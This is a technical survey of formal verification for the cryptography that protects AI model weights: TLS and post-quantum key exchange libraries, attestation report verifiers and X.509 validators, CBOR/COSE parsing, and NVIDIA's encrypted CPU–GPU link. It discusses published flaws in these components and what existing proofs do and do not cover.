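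AWS Labs' *Constant Time Verification Tests for s2n* describes SideTrail proofs about the timing of selected functions, which supplement the CBMC proofs of memory safety. SideTrail allows small variations in running time but requires a proof that they stay below a limit. This suits the defences against Lucky 13, a timing attack on an older TLS encryption mode. TLS 1.3 dropped that mode, so a loader and KMS that accept only TLS 1.3 never run the code that needs those defences.

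### Research libraries with fuller proofs

Project Everest tried to verify all of TLS. It built on miTLS, a verified implementation of TLS 1.2 that its developers did not intend for deployment. The version rewritten in F* can connect to ordinary TLS software, and its record encryption for TLS 1.2 and 1.3 has a complete proof. The team also verified record encryption for QUIC, a newer protocol that combines TLS security with faster connections.

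Everest's developers didn't finish a machine-checked proof of the handshake. They wrote a detailed security proof on paper but never carried it over to the code. Early versions of Windows' QUIC software used the unverified handshake. Ahman and colleagues concluded that components people can adopt one at a time are more likely to be deployed than a complete replacement.

Bertie goes further with the handshake. Bhargavan, Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Security and Functional Verification of Cryptographic Protocol Implementations in Rust*, call the verified library Bert13 and describe it as the first verified post-quantum TLS 1.3 library. They use hax to translate its Rust code for three provers:

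- F* checks that the code parses messages correctly and doesn't crash.
- ProVerif checks protocol properties, such as whether the client is talking to the holder of the server's key.
- SSProve, a framework for computational proofs in Rocq, covers parts of the cryptographic argument.

hax extracts the ProVerif model directly from the program, as Kiefer and Schneider-Bensch (2024), in *Cryptographic protocol verification with hax*, explain. The model is therefore much less likely to drift away from the code. But Bertie supports only one protocol version and cipher suite, and Cryspen (2023) described it as "not yet ready for public consumption".

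Symbolic Software's *Cryspen's Approach to TLS* (2026) reported that Bertie's client accepted any certificate as long as the server could sign with the matching key. The client didn't check who had issued the certificate, whether it had expired or whether it named the right server. A malicious host relaying the TEE's traffic could therefore make its own certificate and pose as the KMS. Bertie also crashed when it received a malformed key-exchange value, so one message could stop a server.

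The missing certificate checks don't contradict the ProVerif result, which concerns whoever holds the certificate's key. But they do make the claim of strong guarantees up to the protocol's interface, in *Bertie*, a page by the project's funder NLnet, seem overstated. The crashes are harder to reconcile with a proof of runtime safety. They came from the file that connects the protocol to libcrux, whose functions were probably treated as trusted in the proofs.

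Symbolic Software found a similar problem in the code that connects libcrux to rustls, a TLS library in Rust. A P-256 signature contains two 32-byte numbers, and the signature format adds a zero byte in front of a number whose first bit is 1, which happens about half the time for each number. The connecting code accepted only 32-byte numbers, so it rejected about 1 − ½ × ½ = ¾ of valid signatures. This bug would prevent a loader from connecting to many servers, but it doesn't let an attacker in.

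OwlC starts from the protocol's design, which a developer writes in a language called Owl that checks its computational security. OwlC then generates a Rust library, and Verus checks that the library sends and receives exactly what the design allows. If the generated code also wrote a secret key to the network, the proof would fail. Singh and colleagues used OwlC to build versions of HPKE and WireGuard that performed as well as unverified commercial ones.

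OwlC's developers haven't applied it to TLS. Users have to trust Owl, Verus, the Rust compiler and the part of OwlC that produces the specification. The generated code calls EverCrypt, but OwlC relies on the assumption that the two libraries' specifications match. OwlC's protection against timing leaks applies only to the Rust source. A developer could use the WireGuard version between a loader and a custom KMS, but WireGuard's key exchange relies on Curve25519, which isn't post-quantum.

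### Why recorded traffic matters

An eavesdropper can save the encrypted weights as they leave storage, along with the TLS conversation in which the KMS releases the data key. Within that conversation, the data key is also encrypted to the TEE's public key. Someone who later broke both the TLS key exchange and this inner encryption could recover the data key and decrypt the saved weights, even if AES-GCM were still sound. Changing the wrapping key wouldn't help, because the eavesdropper would already have copies of the encrypted weights and the encrypted data key.

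Both layers often use RSA or elliptic curves, which a large quantum computer could break. Making either layer post-quantum would protect the recorded key. Post-quantum signatures are less urgent here, since an attacker has to forge a signature during the connection.

The US National Security Agency warned on 2 December 2026 that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the warning, along with advice from Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, to assume that the problem affects anything that uses RSA or elliptic curves. Amazon and seven other companies backed a faster move to post-quantum algorithms the same day in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

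Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced weaknesses in current cryptography. Their researchers had found them while testing unreleased models, and the companies had already told the US government and were withholding their methods. Both companies had planned to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography several years from now. They now aim to finish in the first half of 2027, with critical systems earlier.

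Proofs of X25519 and P-256 code would not protect against weaknesses in elliptic curves themselves. In *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, Otto (2026) argues that the real measure of readiness is the ability to change algorithms.

### How much of mlkem-native is verified?

ML-KEM can replace the elliptic-curve key exchange in TLS. The client sends an ML-KEM public key, and the server uses it to send back an encrypted shared secret. Many TLS programs combine ML-KEM with X25519, so an attacker has to break both. If a future attack breaks ML-KEM, the connection is protected only as long as X25519 remains secure.

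mlkem-native is an open-source implementation that combines C code with fast assembly. AWS engineers helped launch it through a Linux Foundation project instead of writing their own library, as AWS's *Verifying and optimizing post-quantum cryptography at Amazon* explains. Kostic and Chapman counted 191 CBMC proofs for the C code and 36 HOL Light proofs for the assembly in May 2026.

The two sets of proofs establish different things:

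| Code | Proved | Not proved |
|---|---|---|
| C | Memory safety and no integer overflow; correct results in a few simple cases | Correct results for the whole algorithm; secret independence |
| Assembly for 64-bit Arm and x86-64 | Correct results and memory safety; secret independence wherever the routine handles secrets | Resistance to speculative-execution attacks |

Nobody has yet proved that mlkem-native as a whole computes ML-KEM. Its developers test the C code against published results and look for timing leaks under many compilers. The overflow proofs are particularly useful because rare overflows in optimised arithmetic are among the hardest ML-KEM bugs to find by testing. libcrux's developers set out to prove more about their ML-KEM code, but F* hadn't checked all of their proofs.

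The link between the proofs for the C code and those for the assembly depends on people copying numbers correctly. For example, one Arm routine converts a polynomial to NTT form. The engineers proved in HOL Light that if every input is between −8,191 and 8,191, every output is correct modulo 3,329 and lies between −23,594 and 23,594. CBMC can't read that theorem, so an engineer copies the limits by hand into a contract for the C code. The contract doesn't include the statement that the outputs are correct.

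If the engineer typed 13,594 for the output limit, CBMC would accept C code that added two outputs and stored the sum in a signed 16-bit variable, which holds numbers up to 32,767. It would calculate a maximum sum of 27,188, but the real sum could reach 47,188. Both proofs would succeed, and the program could still return a wrong answer. The mlkem-native developers mark these limits with comments telling engineers to keep them in sync, and they run tests that should catch large mistakes. They plan to add a machine-checked link.

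The HOL Light proofs for mlkem-native also may not cover the copy a user builds. They apply to exact machine-code bytes, and a different assembler can turn the same source into different bytes. For example, some x86 assemblers swap the inputs of an addition to save space. That swap is harmless, but mlkem-native has no systematic check that a user's copy contains the proved bytes.

mlkem-native is already in wide use. Kostic (2026), in *Deploying formally verified PQ crypto at scale*, reports that it is part of AWS-LC and of the version going through FIPS validation in 2025 and 2026. rustls uses AWS-LC by default, and libOQS, a popular post-quantum library, has adopted mlkem-native as its default ML-KEM. The assembly makes ML-KEM 2.08 to 2.78 times as fast on Amazon's Graviton processors, so users have little reason to choose the slower C routines that lack proofs of correct results.

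### Two encryptors from different suppliers

The draft SL5 standard relies on redundancy instead of proof for connections between facilities. Thiergart and colleagues require at least two network encryptors in series, from different suppliers, on every such link. The outer device encrypts the inner device's ciphertext, so an attacker who defeats one must still defeat the other. This requirement follows the US National Security Agency's "Rule of Two". Each device must also have FIPS 140-3 validation at Level 3 or higher.

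This protects against flaws in firmware, hardware and key management that a proof about cryptographic code would miss. It protects less if both devices share a weakness. The draft defines different suppliers as different companies, but those companies could still use the same software library or elliptic curve. If somebody broke that curve, both layers could fail. Buyers should therefore compare the devices' algorithms and software as well as their manufacturers.

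Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether even several encryptors can secure a long-distance link against a state attacker. Their draft forbids direct network connections between the isolated areas that hold model weights, and requires physical limits on how fast data can leave each one. Larger transfers, such as a full set of weights, have to be made on encrypted physical media.

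## Are the checks that come before key release verified?

Some of these checks are verified. Before a KMS releases a data key, it must check an attestation report from the machine requesting it. Researchers have verified code for two of the harder parts of this check: validating certificate chains, and reading signed data in CBOR, the compact binary format that AWS uses for its reports. A developer would still have to add the rules about revocation, freshness and approved software, and the code that connects all these parts.

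### What a verifier has to do

The program that checks a report, called a verifier, has seven jobs:

1. Parse the report, which arrives through a host that the attacker may control.
2. Validate the chain of certificates that connects the report's signing key to the manufacturer or cloud provider.
3. Check the signature on the report itself.
4. Check that the manufacturer hasn't revoked any of the certificates.
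5. Check that the report is fresh, usually by looking for a random challenge that the verifier sent.
6. Compare the measurements (hashes of firmware and software) with approved values, and confirm that debugging is off.
7. Confirm that the report covers the public key to which the KMS will encrypt the data key.

The last two jobs take very little code, but a careless specification can still let an attacker through. Suppose a verifier accepts a report if every value on its approved list matches the corresponding measurement. If the list is empty because it failed to load, every report passes. A proof wouldn't catch this unless the specification named the measurements the list must contain.

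### Four report formats

| | AWS Nitro | AMD SEV-SNP | Intel TDX | NVIDIA GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | CBOR, in a signed wrapper called COSE | Fixed binary layout, 1,184 bytes | Fixed-size binary body, then signature data | 64 measurement records and a block of version information |
| Report signature | ECDSA on P-384 | ECDSA on P-384 | ECDSA on P-256 | ECDSA on P-384 |
| Room for the TEE's public key | Up to 1,024 bytes | 64 bytes | 64 bytes | Not needed; the CPU's report covers the key |
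| Revocation | None; certificates expire within hours | Published list | Published lists | Online query |

AWS's Nitro Enclaves are TEEs that run beside an ordinary virtual machine. AWS's *Verifying the root of trust* describes their attestation report as a map with named fields, including the time, the measurements, the signing certificate and the certificates above it. Three optional fields hold a public key, a challenge and any other data the two sides agree on. AWS's KMS can check these reports, but AWS says a developer with a different KMS has to write the rules for comparing measurements. AWS's *Validate a NitroTPM Attestation Document* gives the same validation steps for NitroTPM, which attests ordinary virtual machines.

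AMD and Intel attestation reports have only 64 bytes for the public key, which is too small for an RSA key. A TEE that uses RSA therefore puts a hash of the key in the report and sends the key separately. The verifier has to check the key against that hash, or the host can substitute its own key.

Intel's format also has an extra signature, so the verifier checks two before it reaches the certificate chain. A separate Intel program on the same machine signs the TDX report, and the chip's certified key signs a statement about that program and its key.

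### How an NVIDIA GPU proves its identity

Gu, Valdez and colleagues traced this process on an H100 GPU by intercepting calls in NVIDIA's driver and attestation software (*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*). NVIDIA burns a unique identity key into each GPU during manufacture. When the GPU starts, it combines a built-in secret with measurements of its firmware to derive a second key, the attestation key, which signs its reports. Different firmware therefore produces a different attestation key.

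The chain has five certificates. The GPU supplies the first two, for its attestation key and its identity key. The driver supplies the other three, which NVIDIA calls the Provisioner, Model and Root certificates. The verifier discards the driver's root certificate and uses its own copy, so a compromised driver can't introduce a false root. It also uses an NVIDIA online service to check whether each certificate has been revoked.

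The verifier then requests the report and checks its signature. Each of the report's 64 records holds the hash of one component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration setting. A separate block identifies the driver and firmware versions, which the verifier uses to download reference manifests from another NVIDIA service. These manifests are signed files that list the allowed hashes. Each has its own certificate chain, and the verifier again supplies the root. If every hash in the report matches an allowed one, the user can switch the GPU to its ready state.

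One GPU check involves several certificate chains and two online services. The host can block requests to these services, so the verifier must treat a missing answer as a failure. The verifier downloads the manifest for the version given in the report, so an old driver with a known flaw will match its own manifest. To reject it, the developer has to set a minimum version or rely on NVIDIA to revoke the manifest.

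The verifier that Gu and colleagues studied runs inside the confidential virtual machine, so a remote KMS can rely on its result only after checking the virtual machine's own report.

### Three flaws in a sample verifier

Gonzalez, in *Validating attestation documents produced by AWS Nitro Enclaves*, published example C code on an AWS blog in 2023. The code is there to teach the format, but a developer who copied it into a KMS would inherit three flaws:

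- It reads a 16-bit length from the report and looks for the signature at that distance, without checking that the position is inside its 10,240-byte buffer. The length can be as high as 65,535, so a malformed report can make the program read outside the buffer.
- It turns off OpenSSL's check of certificate dates. Nitro certificates expire after three hours, and AWS tells verifiers to disable revocation lists, so the expiry date is what retires an old signing key. Gonzalez's text does tell readers to check for expiry, but the code doesn't do it.
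- It loads AWS's root certificate into OpenSSL's store of trusted certificates, then adds certificates from the report to the same store. An attacker could include a root certificate of their own and use it to sign a report with any measurements. The chain and the signature would both pass.

The third flaw is by far the worst, because it lets anyone forge a report without special hardware. A proof of memory safety would catch only the first flaw. Catching the third requires a specification that defines which root certificates may end a certificate chain.

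### Verdict: a verified certificate validator

All four formats rely on X.509, the certificate standard that websites also use. An X.509 certificate contains the names of a subject and an issuer, the subject's public key and the issuer's signature. *Towards Practical, End-to-End Formally Verified X.509 Certificate Validators with Verdict* (Lin, McLoughlin and colleagues, 2025) describes a validator written in Rust and proved with Verus. It has three verified parts.

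The parser turns a certificate's bytes into a data structure. The team built it from small parsers for basic items such as integers and dates, and proved that combining them preserves their guarantees. The parser accepts exactly the inputs that the formal specification allows, and two different inputs never produce the same result. Adding bytes to the end of a valid certificate always makes it invalid.

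The path builder searches for a route from the certificate being checked to a trusted root. Several routes can exist, because more than one issuer may have certified the same key. Some earlier libraries stopped searching when the first route failed, which caused a large outage in 2020. Verdict tries each route that doesn't repeat a certificate until one succeeds.

The policy compiler handles all the rules that vary between users, such as those on dates, names and permitted uses. Users write these rules as logical conditions, and the compiler produces Rust code and a proof that the code matches them. For example, it turns a condition on every certificate in a path into a loop. Verus checks the proof, so users don't have to trust the compiler.

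Verdict's main theorem says that it accepts a certificate if and only if a path exists that meets all these conditions:

- it starts at that certificate and ends at a root certificate the user trusts
- every certificate in between is one that the other side supplied
- the policy recognises each certificate as the issuer of the one before it, and the signature is valid under the issuer's key
- no certificate appears twice
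- the policy accepts the path as a whole.

The first condition rules out the worst flaw in Gonzalez's code, because a root certificate from the report is never on the user's list. The "if" direction guarantees that Verdict won't reject a machine that has a valid path.

### Ten million certificate chains

Lin and colleagues wrote policies that imitate Chrome, Firefox and OpenSSL, each in about 400 lines plus 325 lines of shared definitions. They compared these with the original programs on 10,627,993 certificate chains from public logs. The Chrome and Firefox versions gave the same results as the originals on every chain. The OpenSSL version differed on seven, all because OpenSSL did not look for an alternative path.

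A harder test used 5,286 artificial cases designed to expose disagreements. Verdict differed from Chrome on 6, from Firefox on 4 and from OpenSSL on 36. The causes included signature types that Verdict doesn't support and a problem with the clock in the Chrome test.

The average times per chain, in microseconds, were:

| Policy | Original program | Verdict, default signature code | Verdict, faster signature code |
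|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 84 | 174 | 86 |
| Firefox | 167 | 157 | 69 |
| OpenSSL | 97 | 167 | 78 |

The faster version uses AWS-LC for all its signature checks, including unverified code for RSA and P-256. Most of the extra time in the default version therefore comes from the cryptography. Either version is easily fast enough for a KMS, which checks only a few chains each time a server loads a model.

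Users have to trust the specification, their own policy, Verus, the Rust compiler and about 670 lines of glue code that call the signature libraries. They also have to trust some standard text functions and a library that converts dates.

secure-foundations' *Verified X.509 Certificate Validation*, the documentation for version 0.1.0 of Verdict, says that the default build uses only verified primitives. The build takes its RSA and P-256 signature code from libcrux and its P-384 code from AWS-LC. But AWS's proof of its P-384 signature code was incomplete, and AWS no longer lists it. That leaves the weakest proof support for P-384, the curve that attestation uses most. Nitro, AMD and NVIDIA all sign their reports with it.

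### How ARMOR compares

*ARMOR*, by Debnath, Jenkins and colleagues, describes an earlier verified validator of the same name, written in Agda, a language in which programs can include their own proofs. They verified the parser, the chain builder and most of the 27 rules they took from the main internet standard for X.509. The proofs took 12 person-months.

Each part of ARMOR has its own theorem, but no theorem covers the whole validator. An unverified Python program connects the parts and checks the signatures. If that program skipped the signature check, every ARMOR proof would still hold. Verdict's theorem includes the signature check, although Verdict relies on outside libraries to perform it.

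ARMOR was also much slower, taking about 66 milliseconds per chain in Lin and colleagues' tests. That would be a serious problem for a browser but hardly matters for a KMS. A bigger obstacle is that ARMOR checks only RSA signatures in the older PKCS #1 v1.5 format. Nitro, Intel and NVIDIA use elliptic curves in their certificate chains, and AMD uses a newer RSA format called PSS, so ARMOR couldn't check any of their signatures.

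ARMOR follows the written standard strictly, while Verdict lets users choose their own rules. In a test on two million real chains, ARMOR rejected 5,053 because a certificate had the serial number zero, which the standard forbids but most libraries accept. It wrongly rejected another five because its developers had misread a rule about revocation lists. The proof for that rule was sound, and only a comparison with other libraries exposed the mistake.

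### Adapting Verdict to hardware certificates

A developer could keep Verdict's path builder and most of its parser, but would need to make several changes:

- Policy: web policies check that a certificate names the right website, which means nothing for a chip. A policy for NVIDIA's GPUs could instead require exactly five certificates, in the expected order, ending at NVIDIA's root.
- Extra fields: AMD and Intel put firmware versions in certificate fields of their own design. Verdict understands nine standard extensions. The developer would have to describe the new fields in Verdict's format language, which generates verified parsers.
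- Signatures: Verdict supports P-256, P-384 and the older RSA format. AMD's chain would need verified code for RSA-PSS.
- Revocation: a Verdict policy can consult a list of revoked certificates, but other code has to fetch the list. Verdict has no support for the online queries that NVIDIA's verifier makes.
- Time: Verdict takes the current time as an input. If the KMS runs in a TEE and gets the time from the host, an attacker can set the clock back and make an expired certificate look valid.

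Starting from an existing web policy would be risky. Chrome's policy, for example, doesn't check whether the root certificate has expired, but AWS tells verifiers to check the dates of every certificate in the chain.

Lin and colleagues' method can catch this kind of omission. They translated 20 requirements from web standards into logical statements and tried to prove that each policy enforces them. Chrome's policy met 8, Firefox's 10 and OpenSSL's 11. Most of the differences were harmless, and some were deliberate. A developer could use the same method to prove that a hardware policy never accepts an expired certificate or a path that ends at the wrong root.

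### Why a signed report should have only one encoding

CBOR stores a length in as few or as many bytes as the sender likes. A Nitro report with a payload of 5,000 bytes could introduce it in either of these ways:

- `59 13 88`, which means "a byte string, with its length in the next two bytes: 5,000"
- `5A 00 00 13 88`, which means "a byte string, with its length in the next four bytes: 5,000"

Under COSE, the verifier extracts the header and payload, rebuilds a standard message from them, and checks the signature on that message rather than on these bytes. A verifier that accepts both encodings will therefore find the signature valid in both cases.

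Suppose a KMS blocks repeated reports by storing a hash of every message it has accepted, instead of using challenges. An attacker records a report, then breaks into the TEE and steals its private key. Sending the same message again fails because its hash is already stored. But if the attacker changes `59 13 88` to `5A 00 00 13 88`, the message has a new hash and its signature is still valid. If the certificate hasn't expired, the KMS releases the data key, and the attacker decrypts it with the stolen private key.

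A non-malleable format, in which each value has exactly one valid encoding, prevents this change but doesn't solve the whole problem, because ECDSA signatures are malleable too. If (r, s) is a valid signature, so is (r, n − s), where n is a fixed number for the curve. Anyone can compute the second form without a key. The KMS in this example should hash only the signed payload, which the attacker can't alter.

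Encoding errors also occur in widely used libraries. While testing Verdict, Lin and colleagues found that `der`, a Rust library with more than 80 million downloads, encoded the identifiers 1.2.128 and 1.2.0 as the same bytes. Its author has fixed the bug.

### EverCBOR, EverCDDL and verified COSE

*Secure Parsing and Serializing with Separation Logic* (Ramananandro, Ebner et al., 2025) presents verified tools for CBOR, written in F*, that produce C and Rust code. The first tool, EverCBOR, accepts only deterministic CBOR, a stricter form that requires the shortest encoding of every number and a fixed order for map entries. The paper also gives the first machine-checked proof that deterministic CBOR is non-malleable.

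CBOR items can contain other items, so an attacker might send thousands of nested lists to exhaust a parser's memory. EverCBOR avoids this by keeping a count of the items it still expects. The count starts at 1. For each item, the parser subtracts 1 and adds the number of items directly inside it. The list [1, [2, 3]] has the encoding

`82 01 82 02 03`

and the count goes from 1 to 2, 1, 2, 1 and 0. The message is complete when the count reaches zero, and the parser never needs to remember how deeply it is nested. The proof covers the result of this method but not its memory use, which the developers argue from the structure of the code.

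EverCDDL generates parsers from CDDL, a language for describing which fields a CBOR message must contain. AWS describes its Nitro reports in much the same notation. EverCDDL checks that a description is unambiguous before generating code from it. When the team applied it to the COSE standard, they found and corrected two places where the CDDL description didn't match the written rules.

The team then built a small verified program that signs and checks COSE messages using HACL*. They proved that if the program returns a payload, the message contains a valid signature on that payload under the given public key. Checking an 896-byte payload took 58 microseconds, compared with 100 for an unverified version that used OpenSSL.

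This program is close to what a Nitro verifier needs, but three differences prevent its use as one. First, it supports only Ed25519 signatures, and Nitro uses P-384.

Second, AWS doesn't seem to use deterministic CBOR for the payload. Deterministic order puts shorter field names first, so `pcrs`, which holds the measurements, should come before `module_id`. But Gonzalez's code reads `module_id` as the first field, so EverCBOR should reject the payload. A developer could write a parser for AWS's order using the library beneath EverCBOR. Accepting that order would do little harm, because the signature covers the exact bytes of the payload.

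Third, AWS's guide shows each report starting with a tag that identifies it as a COSE message, but Gonzalez found in 2023 that real reports lacked the tag. A verifier that required it, as the guide suggests, would have rejected every genuine report. Developers should therefore test their specifications on real reports before spending months on proofs.

### When a hardware signing key leaks

A proof about a verifier can show that it accepts only reports with valid signatures, but it can't show that genuine hardware made those reports. An attacker who obtains a chip's signing key can write a report that contains the approved measurements and the attacker's public key. Even a perfect verifier will accept this report, and the KMS will then encrypt the data key to the attacker's public key. Researchers have extracted attestation keys from both AMD and Intel server processors.

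A developer can reduce this risk by accepting reports only from its own machines. It would record each chip's public key on delivery and set the verifier's policy to reject reports signed with any other chip's key, including one stolen from a chip elsewhere. This doesn't help if the attacker extracts a key from one of the developer's own chips, which an SL5 attacker might manage.

Nitro customers can't easily make such a list, because AWS issues new short-lived certificates and controls the keys behind them. These customers depend on AWS to protect its signing system. With the other three formats, the manufacturer can revoke a stolen key, but only after somebody discovers the theft.

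## Is the encrypted link between CPU and GPU verified?

The link is mostly unverified. Researchers have formally analysed the protocol that sets up its keys, but no public proof covers the drivers, firmware and hardware that NVIDIA uses to encrypt the data. Much of that code is closed, so outsiders couldn't easily write such proofs.

After the loader decrypts the weights inside the confidential virtual machine, they still have to cross PCIe, the standard connection between a processor and its devices, which the attacker may be tapping. To protect this transfer on its H100 GPU, NVIDIA had to create new firmware and microcode and add protected paths to the driver for CUDA, its platform for running programs on GPUs.

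### Forty-four keys from one handshake

When the virtual machine starts the GPU, NVIDIA's kernel driver opens a session with a control processor on the GPU. They use SPDM, the standard protocol by which a host authenticates a device and agrees session keys with it. The two sides agree on a master secret and derive 44 keys from it, which Gu and colleagues listed in their study of the H100:

| GPU component | Keys | What they protect |
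|---|---|---|
| Copy engines, which move data in bulk | 32 | Large transfers, including weights |
| Control processor | 6 | Driver commands, small memory transfers and fault reports |
| Security processor | 6 | Commands that set up protected channels or erase memory |

The H100 has eight logical copy engines. Each uses separate keys for each direction, and separate keys for applications and the kernel, for a total of 8 × 2 × 2 = 32 keys. Using a different key in each direction stops the host from sending the CPU's own ciphertext back to it as if it came from the GPU.

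According to NVIDIA's operations guide (2025), the driver normally shuts down when nothing is using the GPU, which destroys the keys. The GPU then cannot start a new SPDM session until a reset has wiped it. NVIDIA therefore tells operators to run a small background program that keeps the driver loaded. Without it, a server that went idle might have to load the whole model again.

### A flaw between two SPDM modes

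SPDM takes many ideas from TLS 1.3, but it had much less outside scrutiny during its design. The industry group behind SPDM had published only a three-page threat model, which listed general precautions such as stronger authentication.

Researchers later formally modelled SPDM 1.2's three handshake modes and analysed each separately. A larger model, which let an attacker mix the modes, exposed a serious flaw. In one mode, the device proves its identity with a certificate, and the host may not have to prove anything. In another, each side proves it knows a key they already share. An attacker could start a session in the certificate mode and finish it with the closing message of the shared-key mode. The device would then treat the attacker as a host that knew the shared key.

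The industry group corrected both the standard and its reference implementation. The researchers also used the symbolic prover Tamarin to prove that the corrected protocol has no such attack between modes.

The flaw probably matters less for weights than for other uses of SPDM. It let an attacker impersonate the host, but a GPU that has just been reset contains no weights to steal. Impersonating the GPU would be more dangerous, because the driver would then encrypt the weights with a key the attacker holds.

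A proof of the protocol doesn't cover NVIDIA's implementation. NVIDIA publishes the source code of its kernel driver, which contains the host's half of SPDM, so a developer could try to verify that half. The GPU's half is in closed firmware. If that firmware used a weak source of random numbers, an attacker might be able to predict the keys even if every message matched the proved protocol.

### The path of one block of weights

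Suppose the loader sends the GPU a 1 MB block of weights:

1. The loader calls a CUDA copy function. The block is still plaintext in the virtual machine's private memory.
2. CUDA's user-mode driver asks the kernel driver for the key that protects application data on its way to the GPU.
3. The user-mode driver calls OpenSSL, which encrypts the block on the CPU with AES-GCM.
4. The driver puts the ciphertext and its tag in the staging buffer, which NVIDIA calls a bounce buffer. The host can read and change everything there.
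5. A copy engine on the GPU fetches the ciphertext over PCIe, checks the tag, decrypts the block with built-in AES hardware and writes it to protected GPU memory.

Gu and colleagues observed the key requests and the calls to OpenSSL. They inferred some of the other steps from the GPU's design because the CUDA driver is closed-source.

The protected region can take up about 90 percent of the GPU's memory, and a firewall keeps the host out of it. The H100 doesn't encrypt this memory. In its threat model, NVIDIA treats opening the chip package to probe the memory as impractical, according to *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, an earlier version of the same study. The RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell has its memory chips outside the package and encrypts data on the way to them, as NVIDIA (2025) states in its August release notes.

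| Part of the path | Public source? | Public proof? |
|---|---|---|
| CUDA runtime and user-mode driver | No | No |
| OpenSSL's AES-GCM | Yes | No |
| Kernel driver, including its half of SPDM | Yes | No |
| GPU firmware, including its half of SPDM | No | No |
| AES hardware in the copy engines | No | No |

OpenSSL is the easiest part to improve because verified implementations of AES-GCM already exist. But NVIDIA recommends OpenSSL 3.5.0 or later because it encrypts faster with AVX-512 instructions, and AWS-LC's proof of AES-GCM doesn't cover its AVX-512 code. Operators who follow NVIDIA's advice are therefore moving away from the kind of code that has been verified.

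Gu and colleagues recorded the CUDA driver's encryption calls by making it load a modified copy of OpenSSL. A developer could conceivably substitute EverCrypt the same way, but would need a wrapper that presents EverCrypt's functions through OpenSSL's interface, and that wrapper would be unverified. The developer would also have to retest the substitution after each CUDA update, because NVIDIA could change how its closed-source driver calls OpenSSL.

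### What happens when the nonces run out?

Software sends work to a copy engine through a channel. Each channel has one counter for data going to the GPU and another for data coming back. Each counter increases after every encryption or decryption in its direction and supplies the nonces, which NVIDIA calls IVs. If the host replays an old block, the GPU tries to decrypt it with the current nonce, and the tag check fails.

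Channels on the same copy engine share keys, so they must never use the same nonce. Each nonce therefore needs a part that differs between channels. A tool such as Dafny could check this rule in the driver's code, but the closed-source CUDA driver and the GPU would have to follow it too.

NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes describe a 96-bit nonce for each virtual copy engine. When the available values run out, transfers fail and the application crashes, which is much safer than starting again from zero and reusing nonces.

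The warning suggests that only part of the nonce counts messages. If all 96 bits counted messages, a billion transfers per second would take about 2.5 trillion years to exhaust them. A 32-bit counter would run out in 12 hours at 100,000 transfers per second. Loading a 2 TB model in 1 MB blocks needs 2 million nonces, so the main concern is a server that runs for weeks and exchanges many small messages with its GPU.

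Changing the keys allows the counters to start again safely. In its early H100 release notes, NVIDIA listed key rotation as a missing feature. By August 2025, NVIDIA was telling users in the notes to rotate keys often "in supported modes". It listed rotation as unsupported in the eight-GPU Hopper mode and in both single-GPU Blackwell modes, which leaves the single-GPU Hopper mode. To get new keys in the eight-GPU mode, operators have to shut down and relaunch the virtual machine, then repeat the attestation check, key release and weight loading.

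Rotation also limits how much data the GPU and driver encrypt under one key. NVIDIA's *Confidential Computing definitions* include minimum and maximum rotation thresholds expressed as "attacker advantage". This measures how much better than guessing an attacker could do at telling ciphertext from random bits. After encrypting n blocks of 16 bytes under one key, the standard estimate for AES in this mode is about

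n² / 2¹²⁹

For one 2 TB load, n is 1.25 × 10¹¹ and the advantage is a negligible 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ or so. If a link used one key at 50 GB per second for a year, the advantage would reach about 1 in 70,000. The attacker would still not be close to recovering the key, but a cautious operator would have changed it long before then.

### What the host could still see

Gu and colleagues assigned one H100 to a confidential virtual machine on an AMD server and looked for anything the host could read or alter. They added monitoring code to NVIDIA's open-source drivers, recorded the CUDA driver's calls to OpenSSL, and inspected the shared memory from the host. They compared what they saw with NVIDIA's patents, which describe some of the closed components.

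The researchers tested the firewall by reading all 4,194,304 positions in the GPU's control-register space. With confidential computing on, 99.78 percent returned zero, but 1,042 positions still returned other values. NVIDIA doesn't document what most of these registers do, so the researchers couldn't tell whether any were dangerous. They asked NVIDIA to explain which registers it leaves exposed and why.

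They then identified six paths that data takes between the virtual machine and the GPU:

| Path | What the host could see or change | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Driver commands to the control processor | Queue positions, sequence numbers and message sizes | Encrypt the metadata as well as the commands |
| Small memory transfers through the control processor | Timing that distinguishes large transfers from small ones | Make the timing constant or add random variation |
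| Reports of GPU memory faults | A pointer that moves when a fault occurs | None; the researchers rated the risk as low |
| Unified virtual memory, which moves pages between CPU and GPU | Queue pointers and completion signals for the setup channel | Encrypt these fields |
| Memory erasure | The erase commands and their completion signals | Protect the channel more strongly |
| CUDA operations, including copies of weights | Unknown | None; the code is closed |

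The first path leaked the most. The driver and the control processor exchange commands through queues in shared memory. The commands are encrypted, but their headers aren't. When a command takes up more than one slot, its size alone often reveals its type.

An attacker can find these queues without knowing their location in advance. The GPU locates each piece using a table of 129 addresses, the first of which is the table's own. The attacker can check the start of every 4,096-byte page of memory until one contains its own address. From the table, the attacker can find the queue headers, which record the next positions to read and write. Gu and colleagues concluded that by changing these positions, the host could make the GPU skip, repeat or reorder commands.

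The timing signal was weaker. The researchers recorded 4,394 small transfers over the life of one virtual machine. Transfers of 4,096 bytes took clearly longer than those of 8 to 256 bytes, but size made little difference within the smaller range. An attacker who watched the command queue could therefore learn roughly how large a transfer was, but not what it contained.

Unified virtual memory starts with the security processor setting up 16 pairs of protected channels. The host can alter the pointers to this processor's commands, but it can't easily substitute its own commands, because the driver signs the genuine ones and the processor checks the signatures. Once the protected channels are running, the driver encrypts the commands it sends through them, and the GPU encrypts its completion signals.

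The erasure path has a similar gap. The driver signs its commands to erase memory, so the host can read them but can't change them undetected. The security processor can decrypt data but can't encrypt it, and it sends back its completion signals without protection. The host might be able to forge one of these signals so that the driver treats the memory as erased before the GPU has finished erasing it. The driver has an unused encryption key for this channel, and the researchers suspect that NVIDIA plans to encrypt the commands later.

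None of these leaks exposed any weights. But weights normally travel by the CUDA path, which Gu and colleagues couldn't assess. They saw the CUDA driver fetch the right kinds of keys and call encryption functions, but couldn't confirm that it encrypts everything it should, including the details of each program it launches on the GPU. They concluded in their presentation slides that the system "secures bulk data, but not always the context around it".

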